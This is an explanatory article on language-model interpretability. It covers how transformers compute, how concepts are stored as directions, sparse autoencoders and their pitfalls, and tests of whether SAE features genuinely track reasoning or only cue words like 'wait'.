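# Identifying concept features and pre-output reasoning in large language models

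## What happens inside a model before it writes a word

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, computing a very large number of intermediate values along the way. Interpretability is the study of what these values represent. Researchers look for patterns of activity that track recognisable things, such as an emotion, a goal or a step of reasoning. They also test whether a model has worked out some or all of an answer before writing any of it. This research concerns representation and computation, and does not settle whether a model has experiences.

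### From text to scores

Most current language models are transformers, a network design that starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Words are often split in odd places. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, note that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model then looks up a starting vector for each token, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. In the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, each token position has a vector of 4,096 numbers, which passes through 32 layers.

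Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention moves information between positions, but only forwards: a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones. The feed-forward block works within a single position. Both add their output to the vector already there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream:

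state after layer *n* = starting vector + everything that layers 1 to *n* have added

All the layers pass information through this one channel. What a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. Here, an activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token position.

After the last layer, a step called unembedding multiplies the final vector by a fixed table of weights to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities, and the software uses these to pick a token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and yields one new token. The software appends that token to the text and runs the model again. The model computes a prediction at every position, but only the scores at the last position determine the next token. That position is also the only one with access to the whole prompt.

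In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave their model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At the start, the vector at "is" encodes little more than the word "is". Over the following layers, attention brings in information from "legs", "animal" and "webs", and the feed-forward blocks transform it. By the last layer, "8" has the highest score.

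The obvious route from the prompt to "8" goes through "spider", a word that appears in neither. A value or concept on the way to an answer is called an intermediate. A network could in principle have learned a direct link from web-spinning and legs to the number eight, so it takes an experiment to find out whether the model uses the intermediate. When the Anthropic team replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, the answer changed to "6".

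*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, follows a close variant of that prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", through the 34 layers of Google's Gemma 3 4B. It applies the model's final scoring step at intermediate layers, which gives a rough view of the prediction at each point. Lower layers gave filler such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

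### Concepts as directions

Single numbers in a language model's activations rarely seem to stand for one concept, so researchers look for directions instead. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the model stores "spider" along (1, 0) and "legs" along (0, 1). The activation (3, 1) then contains three units of spider and one of legs. The dot product of the activation and the spider direction multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives the spider strength, 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. The same calculation with the legs direction gives 1.

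A feature is a direction, or some other simple pattern in activations, that researchers take to stand for one property, but the term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron. They wrote with the last one in mind but said they were not very attached to it.

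The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store concepts as directions. Early support came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". The hypothesis also fits the design of networks. They mostly multiply and add, so a later layer can pick up a concept in a single step if that concept lies along a direction.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They complain that many of these papers use the hypothesis to justify linear methods without testing it. The strong version, that every feature is a direction, has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute because its defenders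 can exclude any feature that turns out not to be a direction. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim limited to one model, layer, feature and dataset.

Researchers trained a small GPT on records of Othello games and then tried to read the board from its activations. A linear readout that classified stones as black or white was right only 62–75% of the time. When they changed the categories to "my stone" and "your stone", accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth layer. The activations had represented the board linearly all along, but the first readout had used the wrong categories.

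Two numbers allow only two perpendicular directions. If the toy model above also has to represent "web", the direction for "web" must be at an angle to the others, say at (0.6, 0.8). Reading "web" from the activation (3, 1) then gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, a strong reading for a concept that was not added to the activation. Superposition means storing more concepts than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions, and the false reading is called interference. *Math for AI safety* (2026) has a milder example with five directions spread evenly around a plane, in which the readout of one concept is 1.31 instead of 1 because its neighbour is also active.

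Interference does little harm if few concepts are active at once. Elhage and Hume's team trained tiny networks to represent five features with two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, they kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

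The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so an activation of 4,096 numbers could hold many more than 4,096 concepts. It is less certain whether large models work like the toy ones, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged. If they do, researchers can't identify the concepts by examining an activation one number at a time. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to separate these concepts. They learn to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of features.

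*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents three concepts as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one concept is active, a readout that discards negative scores recovers it exactly. When all three are equally active, the directions cancel to (0, 0), which is also the activation when no concept is active, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

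### Two meanings of "before the answer"

A claim that a model had something "before the answer" may mean that it appeared in an earlier layer. In the forward pass that produces "8", "spider" may be readable in the middle layers, which run before the last ones. This is unsurprising in itself, since any network with many layers has to do some of its work before the end.

The claim may instead be that information is present at an earlier position in the text than where the model writes it. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude the line "The soldier marched into the night," and could read "fight" from its activations at the start of the next line, several words before it wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The claim can also apply to a chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before a final answer. If the answer is already readable at the last token of the prompt, before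 the reasoning starts, it is fair to ask how much the written steps contributed. Finding "spider" in the middle layers of a single pass doesn't raise that question.

Through attention, each layer draws on what earlier positions held one layer below, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes. A result that first forms at layer 30 of an early position can therefore reach later positions only from layer 31 upwards. To use it in lower layers, the model must write it out as a token and read it back in. Each pass depends only on the trained weights and the text so far. The internal states kept from earlier tokens add no further information, since the same text would produce them again.

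### Present, computed and used

Suppose "spider" can be read from the activation at the end of the web-spinning prompt. The weakest claim is that the information is present there. A stronger claim is that the model computed it there by inferring it from the rest of the prompt. The claim that usually matters most is that later layers depend on it to produce "8".

A readout can show "spider" even if the model hasn't inferred it. If the prompt began "A spider spins webs", the readout could just be copying a word from the text. Even without "spider" in the prompt, "webs" and "spider" appear together so often in ordinary writing that the vector for one may point partly towards the other from the first layer.

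Information can also be present in an activation without the model using it for a given task. The Anthropic team showed Claude passages in Spanish and could read the word "Spanish" from its activations during four kinds of task. They then used the directions they had found to replace Spanish with French. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, Claude now answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, presumably using some other representation of the language.

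Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish forming a representation from using it. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, from "statistically encoded" up to an account that predicts what happens under new interventions. Neither scheme has a separate level for "computed here", which is unfortunate because it is the hardest of the three to establish.

Most of the evidence comes from four tools. The first is the probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a label from activations. A linear probe takes a dot product with a learned direction and adds a constant. A good score on new examples shows that the activations contain the information, or something correlated with it, but not that the model uses it. A bad score is also weaker evidence of absence than it looks. Shi and colleagues describe a single number that holds two rare yes-or-no concepts, one as +1 and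 the other as −1. Reading positive and negative values separately recovers both concepts except when both are active. The best linear reading captures only half the variance of each, however rare they are.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to a model's activations during a run. If behaviour changes, later layers respond to that direction, which is some evidence that the model uses it. But the model may be responding to an activation that never occurs in normal operation. Overlap between directions also makes the result harder to interpret. Adding two units of spider to the toy activation changes it to (5, 1), which also raises the web reading from 2.6 to 3.8. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) warns that real directions are rarely fully perpendicular and can drift from layer to layer.

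Ablation instead removes a direction or component. Removing the spider direction changes (3, 1) to (0, 1), and if the model then loses the answer, that is evidence that it needed that direction. However, the web reading also falls, to 0.8, so the loss may still be due to a neighbouring direction. If the model keeps the answer, a backup component may have taken over, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In one study, backup components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, making an important part look much less important than it was.

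Patching allows a more precise test by replacing an activation with the corresponding one from another run. For example, researchers can run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation overwritten by the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and later layers use it. The choice of prompts determines what the test finds, so pairing the English sentence with an Italian one about the same building would instead locate activations that carry information about the language.

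The direction of the copy also matters. Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with a wrong one tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The results can differ if an answer requires two components together, because corrupting either one breaks the answer but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

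Even a clean patching result does not settle whether the model computed the information at the patched layer. An activation from layer 20 carries everything that layers 1 to 19 computed, so a successful patch shows that the information was present by then but gives little evidence about which layer produced it. Comparing readouts across layers helps more. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the Anthropic researchers tracked three numbers at the final position in Claude Opus 4.5. The number 21 reached the top of the readout first, 42 followed about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. None of the three numbers is in the prompt, and they appeared in the order the calculation requires, which copying would not easily produce.

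## Finding features without labels using sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a concept that someone has thought of and labelled. In the Othello experiment, probes trained on the labels "black" and "white" missed that the model stored the board as "mine" and "yours". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this problem because it learns from activations alone. It produces a dictionary of directions, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction stands for, if anything.

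### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE is a small network with two layers. The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activation:

strength of feature *i*: *fᵢ* = max(0, *eᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)

rebuilt activation: *x̂* = *c* + *f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + *f₃d₃* + …

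Here *eᵢ* is the encoder's list of weights for feature *i*, *dᵢ* is that feature's direction, and *b* and *c* are constants. The encoder replaces negative strengths with zero, so a feature is either off or present in some positive amount. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has numbers. Training adjusts all these values, while the language model itself stays fixed, to lower the average of

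loss = squared distance between *x* and *x̂* + λ × sum of the strengths

The second term is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets how much it counts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its direction. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without changing the rebuilt activation.

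Take the toy directions again: spider (1, 0), legs (0, 1) and web (0.6, 0.8). If the model adds two units of spider and one of web, the activation is (2.6, 0.8). Plain dot products would read 2.6 for spider, 2.2 for web and 0.8 for legs, which are all too high because the directions overlap. But the encoder's weights need not match the directions. Suppose it has learned (1, −0.75) for spider, (0, 1.25) for web and (−1.33, 1) for legs, with all constants at zero:

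- spider: 2.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 2
- web: 1.25 × 0.8 = 1
- legs: −1.33 × 2.6 + 0.8 ≈ −2.7, which becomes 0

The decoder then returns 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), an exact copy of the activation. A mix of 2.6 spider and 0.8 legs would also rebuild it exactly, but those strengths add up to 3.4 instead of 3, so the right answer has a lower penalty.

Training doesn't always recover the concepts that the model used. The activation (3, 1) in the earlier example came from three units of spider and one of legs, a total of 4. But 2.25 units of spider and 1.25 of web also give (3, 1), for a total of only 3.5. Training would favour this second mix, even though the model never added web. The method assumes that the description with the smallest total is the true one, and nothing in the loss tests this assumption.

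The penalty also makes strengths too low, an effect called shrinkage. With λ = 0.5, the exact copy of (2.6, 0.8) has a loss of 1.5. Reducing spider from 2 to 1.9 adds 0.01 to the error but cuts the penalty by 0.05, so the loss falls to 1.46. The top-k variant removes this cause of shrinkage by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the *k* largest strengths and setting the rest to zero. But top-k with *k* = 2 still allows either account of (3, 1), since each uses two features.

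### From a numbered direction to a named feature

Each feature in a trained dictionary is a direction identified only by a number. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and collect the passages where the feature is strongest. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, did this with 1.7 million sentences and a dictionary of 36,864 features for SmolLM2, a small open model. They kept the top 16 passages for each feature, marked the token where the feature was active, and asked GPT-5 mini for a short description starting with "This neuron captures".

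Some descriptions are clear, such as the one for feature 3522, which covers keyboard keys and shortcuts. But the description of feature 11714 combines file extensions like "yml", the M in "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". A language model will give a description even if the passages have nothing in common, so each description is a hypothesis that needs testing on text that wasn't used to write it.

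One such test gives the description to a language model and asks it to predict the feature's strength on new passages. Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 passages for each of several features, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). For one of these, which they had named "Golden Gate Bridge", the strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. These grades measure specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Sensitivity, whether the feature is active when the concept is present, is harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept. The team did only a basic check of sensitivity, using the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. On average, no other feature was as active on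 those sentences.

Testing changed the team's description of another feature. The feature was active on "rihgt", a misspelt variable name in a Python program. It was also active on the same typo in two other programming languages, but not in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general typo detector. The team then found that it was active on division by zero and on invalid inputs, which contain no typos. The researchers concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code, though probably not every kind.

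This evidence shows only what makes a feature active. To test what a feature does, researchers set its strength by hand while the model runs. Claude produced an error message for a program that had no errors when the code-error feature was set to three times its highest natural value. When the feature was set to a large negative value, Claude gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug. Claude also reported that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3 when an "addition" feature was turned up, and said that the function adds its inputs. These effects closely match the features' descriptions, which is good evidence that the names are roughly right. However, the strengths are far outside the normal range. The best-known result, in which Claude claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge, came from setting a feature to ten times its natural maximum, so it gives little idea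 of how much the feature matters in ordinary use.

Ablation avoids that problem because it only removes what is already there. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels' and removed each active feature in turn to measure how much the preference for "sad" over "happy" fell. The two features with the largest effect were one that responds to a wish to be alone and one that responds to sadness, which was active at "John feels", before any word for sadness had appeared. Several features with high average activation, such as one for the word "be" in "want to be", had much less effect, so activation strength is a poor guide to which features produced the answer.

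### From one-layer models to current ones

Before large language models existed, Olshausen and Field used dictionary learning to model how biological neurons might represent natural images. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) gave researchers a reason to apply it to transformers. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and a separate team led by Cunningham used SAEs to find interpretable features in small transformers. Anthropic's model had a single layer, and the features found in it included ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences.

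Templeton and colleagues tested whether this would work on a large model by training three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. Many features responded to a concept in several languages, and some responded to pictures of it, although the SAEs were trained only on text. Most features were also not copies of individual neurons, since for 82% of those the team checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Other groups have since trained SAEs on GPT-4 and on open models.

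Anthropic never released the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders couldn't repeat the work. More recent dictionaries are easier to study. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The SAEs use the top-k rule with *k* at 50 or 100 and have between 32,000 and 128,000 features per layer. When one model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the team found a highly active Chinese-language feature and suppressed it, and the Chinese text disappeared.

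Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 provides SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) used one of its 65,000-feature SAEs to choose 100 training examples for other models. On a combined score for instruction-following and general benchmarks, their method did better than two methods that don't use SAEs when they trained a Llama model, but worse than both when they trained a Qwen model. Such mixed results are fairly typical for practical uses of SAEs.

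### What the dictionaries leave out or distort

Explained variance is the usual measure of how well an SAE rebuilds activations. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that always returns the average activation. The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs reached at least 0.65, so the features that the researchers interpreted left out up to 35% of the variance.

In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active across a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million working features. Better training can fix this, and *Qwen-Scope* reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all of its SAEs. Rare concepts are a harder problem. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary would need around a billion working features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They thought that finding every feature in every layer would take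 far more computing power than it took to train Claude.

Larger dictionaries add new concepts and also divide existing features into several, which is called feature splitting. A single "San Francisco" feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary became two in the 4-million-feature dictionary and eleven in the largest. The number of features for a concept therefore depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose. If removing one of the eleven doesn't change the model's behavior, the other ten may be the reason.

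In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose a model represents a spider by adding one unit of "animal" and one unit of a perpendicular "spider" direction. A dictionary with those two directions needs a total strength of 2. But if the dictionary's spider direction already includes the animal part, a single feature with a strength of about 1.41 represents the spider equally well, and the loss is lower. The "animal" feature is then active for dogs and horses but off for spiders. The passages that activate it most strongly would all be about animals, so someone naming the feature from those passages wouldn't notice the gap. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists absorption among the documented ways SAEs learn corrupted features.

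Their own experiments test whether SAEs find the right features. The true features of a real model are unknown, so they built artificial activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were common and others very rare. Four types of SAE all reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, while a top-k SAE recovered 43%. In an easier version where every direction was equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9%, which shows that an SAE can recover the directions even with so many in so small a space. A close relative called BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 in this version, and its explained variance of about 0.67 did not reveal the failure.

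The same team then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, with parts of the SAE fixed at or near random values. In one version, every dictionary direction had to stay close to its random starting point. These handicapped SAEs should have done much worse than normal ones. Instead the scores were close:

| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Normal SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
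| Automated interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This result makes a good interpretability score much weaker evidence. If features near random directions get convincing names, a convincing name can't show that a feature is one of the model's own. The result doesn't prove that normal SAEs learn nothing, because the handicapped ones still trained their other parts, and their features only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, which leaves a fair amount of room to learn.

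### Comparisons with simpler methods

In 2025, several teams compared SAEs with simpler tools on practical tasks, and the SAEs mostly did worse. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts, including kinds of prompt that the detector hadn't seen in training. Linear probes on the raw activations did better and took little compute. After this and related results, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

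Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison between probes trained on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B and probes trained on SAE features. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and concentrated on hard conditions, such as few examples or wrong labels, where ready-made concepts ought to help most. The SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. The team's post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that newer SAEs rebuild activations more accurately, but that this may be a poor guide to their usefulness.

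AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025), tests how well methods detect concepts and steer a model towards them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) summarise its results in *Position*. On 500 concepts, four simpler methods, including a linear probe and simply asking a language model, detected the concept better than SAEs did. For steering, the model had to answer a request such as "where should I visit today?" fluently while bringing in a given concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt and fine-tuning the model on examples both worked better than turning up the concept's SAE feature.

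It isn't very surprising that probes detect concepts better than SAE features do. An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they lose whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. A probe also learns from labels for the exact concept, while the nearest SAE feature may be split or partly absorbed. The SAE could have made up for this by making the relevant information easier to pick out from few examples, but in these tests that advantage was too small to do so.

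Some results favour SAEs. Templeton and colleagues made directions for a few concepts by subtracting the activations of one or a few contrasting examples. They couldn't interpret these directions, and most failed to steer Claude where SAE features had succeeded, so the SAE did help with so little data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also mentions earlier successes, such as removing bias from a classifier, but notes that each concerned a single example and that the baselines varied in rigour. By December 2025, Nanda (2025) was describing a wider change at Google DeepMind in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards methods that prove useful on measurable tasks.

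### Looking for concepts that nobody specified

Peng and colleagues think these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task, because in each one the researcher starts with a concept. If you already know you want to detect basketball players, you can collect examples and train a probe. A probe doesn't help if you want to know which of thousands of possible concepts explains something, and they argue that SAEs are good at finding this out.

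In one example, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on numerical representations of news headlines, select the features that predict how many readers each headline attracted, and have a language model name those features. This produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods such as topic modelling. Researchers applied a similar procedure to the human ratings that companies use to train chatbots and found that raters often preferred toxic responses. Anthropic used transcoders, which are related to SAEs, to study how Claude plans a rhyme before writing the line.

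An unreliable feature does less harm in this kind of work than in a detector, where its errors affect the result without a later check. If an SAE feature leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protest attract readers, they can test this by labeling the headlines for protest directly, without using the feature again.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers will consider known concepts the more important problem. Their argument is also difficult to apply to interpretability. The claim about headlines concerns readers, so it doesn't matter whether the language model itself uses "protest" as a feature. It does matter for a claim about how a model works, and the partly random SAEs show that interpretable features can come from a dictionary that has learned rather little about the model. The defence is convincing for SAEs as a source of hypotheses about data, but checking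 hypotheses about the model has to include interventions on the model.

### Features that are not single directions

An SAE also assumes that each concept is a direction with a strength. The days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, don't fit this assumption. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each following day is a seventh of a turn further around, Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). A model could compute "two days after Friday" by rotating Friday's position by two sevenths of a turn, which gives Sunday.

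Locating a day on the circle takes two numbers, but they aren't two separate concepts. Separate concepts can occur in any combination, whereas here the first number leaves at most two possible values for the second. Neither number has a sensible name either. The first, for example, is high for Monday, moderate for Tuesday and Sunday, and lowest for Thursday and Friday.

An SAE can rebuild all seven points, but the sparsity penalty discourages representing them as a circle. With a separate feature for each day, every day has a total strength of 1. With features for right, left, up and down, Friday's total is 0.90 + 0.43 = 1.33, and every day except Monday has a larger penalty than before. Training will therefore tend to produce seven features, "Monday" to "Sunday", each with a clear name. The names don't show that the days form a cycle, so a researcher would have to look for it in the angles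 between the seven directions.

Steering also goes wrong. Adding one unit of Tuesday to Monday gives (1.62, 0.78), which has an angle halfway between the two days and is nearly twice as long as either. Adding more Tuesday brings the angle closer to Tuesday's but moves the activation further from the circle. To change the day and keep the activation on the circle, an experimenter has to replace both numbers. Templeton and colleagues considered it quite plausible that models contain many such shapes in superposition, and an SAE would break each of them into pieces in the same way.

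### What an unlabelled dictionary can show

When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", the active features included one for people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it. Others were for ghosts and souls, and for artificial intelligence that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The sparse autoencoder found these features without labels. A labelled search could easily have missed the first one, because a researcher listing concepts to probe for might well have left out insincere politeness.

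A feature's name is based on other texts, so it doesn't show how Claude uses the feature in a particular conversation. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a model might use features for emotion when telling a user that it has no emotions. Similarly, a feature for deception may be active because the model is following a story about a liar. Steering or ablating a feature during the conversation can show whether it affects the answer.

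The absence of a feature is even weaker evidence, because a dictionary can miss concepts the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

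## Trying to falsify features said to mark reasoning

A feature for reasoning is harder to check than one for the Golden Gate Bridge, because anyone can see whether a passage mentions the bridge. Models that reason in writing often use words like "wait", "maybe" and "therefore", so a feature that is active whenever a model reasons may only be detecting those words.

### Choosing features by contrast

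Researchers usually look for reasoning features in a trained SAE by running the model on text with and without written-out reasoning, then keeping the features whose strengths differ most. This method is called contrastive selection. A common measure of the difference is Cohen's *d*, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If a feature averages 6 on reasoning text and 2 on other text, with a standard deviation of 5, *d* is 0.8, which by convention is a large effect.

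Other methods start from particular words. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) compares solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with reference solutions to the same problems, and picks ten words that are much more common in the model's solutions. Its ReasonScore is high for features that are active mostly within a few tokens of these words and that respond to many of the ten. *Resa* (2025) uses a narrower cue, looking for features that are active only at the markers that open and close a model's reasoning.

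All of these methods select for features that correlate with reasoning text, so they will find such features. Evidence that the features affect the model's behavior has to come from other experiments, mostly steering.

### Steering results

Galichin's team applied ReasonScore to a 65,536-feature SAE for a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. After reading passages for the top 200 features, they judged that 46 tracked uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They amplified each of the 46 while the model solved problems from MATH-500, a maths benchmark. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, and eight lowered it by up to four points.

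The team further tested those nine features and one that shortened the reasoning. The most successful feature raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of only four of the 30 problems. The gains on MATH-500 were at most 2.2 points, and some of that is probably luck because the team used the same benchmark to choose the features. One feature made the reasoning up to 20.5% longer, but the one that did best on AIME made it slightly shorter, so extra length can't explain the AIME gain. *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports similarly uneven results, with accuracy gains of up to 4.8% on some problem sets and no significant gain on another.

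Galichin and colleagues also checked whether the 46 features exist in the original Llama model. An SAE had matching directions for only 4% of them when that model read reasoning text, compared with 51–60% when the fine-tuned model did. Both models read the word "wait" in that text, so a plain word detector should have appeared in both. This is better evidence than the accuracy gains, but the team acknowledges that matching can fail if a direction rotates during fine-tuning. A word detector that had rotated would therefore also look new.

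In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered reasoning models without using an SAE. GPT-4o labelled passages in reasoning chains for 500 tasks as backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing an example and so on. The direction for backtracking was the average activation at backtracking passages minus the average over the whole dataset. On 50 new tasks, adding this direction made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The directions for uncertainty and for testing examples had the same effect on those behaviours.

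This comparison uses only reasoning text, so topic differences matter less than they would between maths and web pages. Each labelled passage also included the token just before it, where "wait" has not yet appeared. However, the labels for the steered output also depend on its wording, so measured backtracking could rise even if the model only started more sentences with "Wait" and reconsidered nothing.

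Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, suppressed features instead. They trained one SAE on a DeepSeek model while it wrote out its reasoning, and another on the same model while it answered directly. They suppressed the three features with the highest total activation in the reasoning mode, one at a time. The output became more repetitive and 107–454% longer, and the model put its final answer in the required box at most 10% of the time. Suppressing one feature added 34 phrases like "wait" and "let me" per 1,000 tokens, while suppressing another removed 19.

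Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formatting share features, and that the model compensates for the disruption by writing more. A simpler explanation is that suppressing these features damages the model generally. A feature can have a high total because it is active in nearly everything the model writes, and losing such a feature might break any kind of output. Suppressing randomly chosen features that are equally active would help separate the two explanations, but they compare the suppressed model only with the unaltered one.

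### Three criteria and a test with inserted words

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that contrastive tests and steering can't distinguish reasoning from the words that usually accompany it. A feature that only detects "wait" would easily pass the contrastive test. Turning it up could also make the model write "wait" more often, and a model that has just written "wait" is likely to reconsider something, even though the feature doesn't represent reconsidering.

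They therefore require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- It stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning.
- It stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

The team used six open models and two sets of reasoning text, one of hard maths problems and one of questions from many fields. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer, reasoning dataset and ranking measure, they took up to 100 features with the largest contrast. These lists already gave some reason for doubt, because a feature for reasoning in general should be in the top 100 for both reasoning datasets, and in the Gemma 3 models only 11 to 32 of the features were.

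To test the second criterion, the researchers found the tokens on which each feature was most active and inserted a few of them into 64-token passages of ordinary text. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start or adding a short phrase, and used whichever had the largest effect. The inserted tokens significantly raised the activation of 45–90% of the features in the 14 main configurations, and 43–96% in all 22, according to their tables.

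These percentages include effects as small as *d* = 0.2, a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation. Large effects, with *d* of at least 0.8, occurred for 44% of features on average in the main configurations, but for only 1–8% in two older Gemma 2 models. Choosing the best of eight attempts also raises the figures somewhat.

In one configuration, Ma and colleagues compared feature strengths on ordinary text, on ordinary text with a few words inserted, and on reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the insertion closed about a third of the gap between ordinary and reasoning text. The averages were 417, 550 and 558, which would mean it closed almost the whole gap, but they depend heavily on a few very strong features.

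Even a large effect doesn't prove that a feature only detects a word. "Wait" often signals a change of mind, so a model that reads it in a news article may reasonably represent that the writer is about to reconsider. The test shows that the word is enough to activate the feature, but not whether the feature represents the word itself or what the word suggests.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours the cue

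There is also a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to pick out cue words. Suppose an SAE has a separate, perpendicular direction for everything in an activation. If *x* is the amount of the activation along one of these directions, the strength that minimises the training loss has the size

max(|*x*| − λ/2, 0)

where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. The penalty takes λ/2 off every direction and removes anything smaller.

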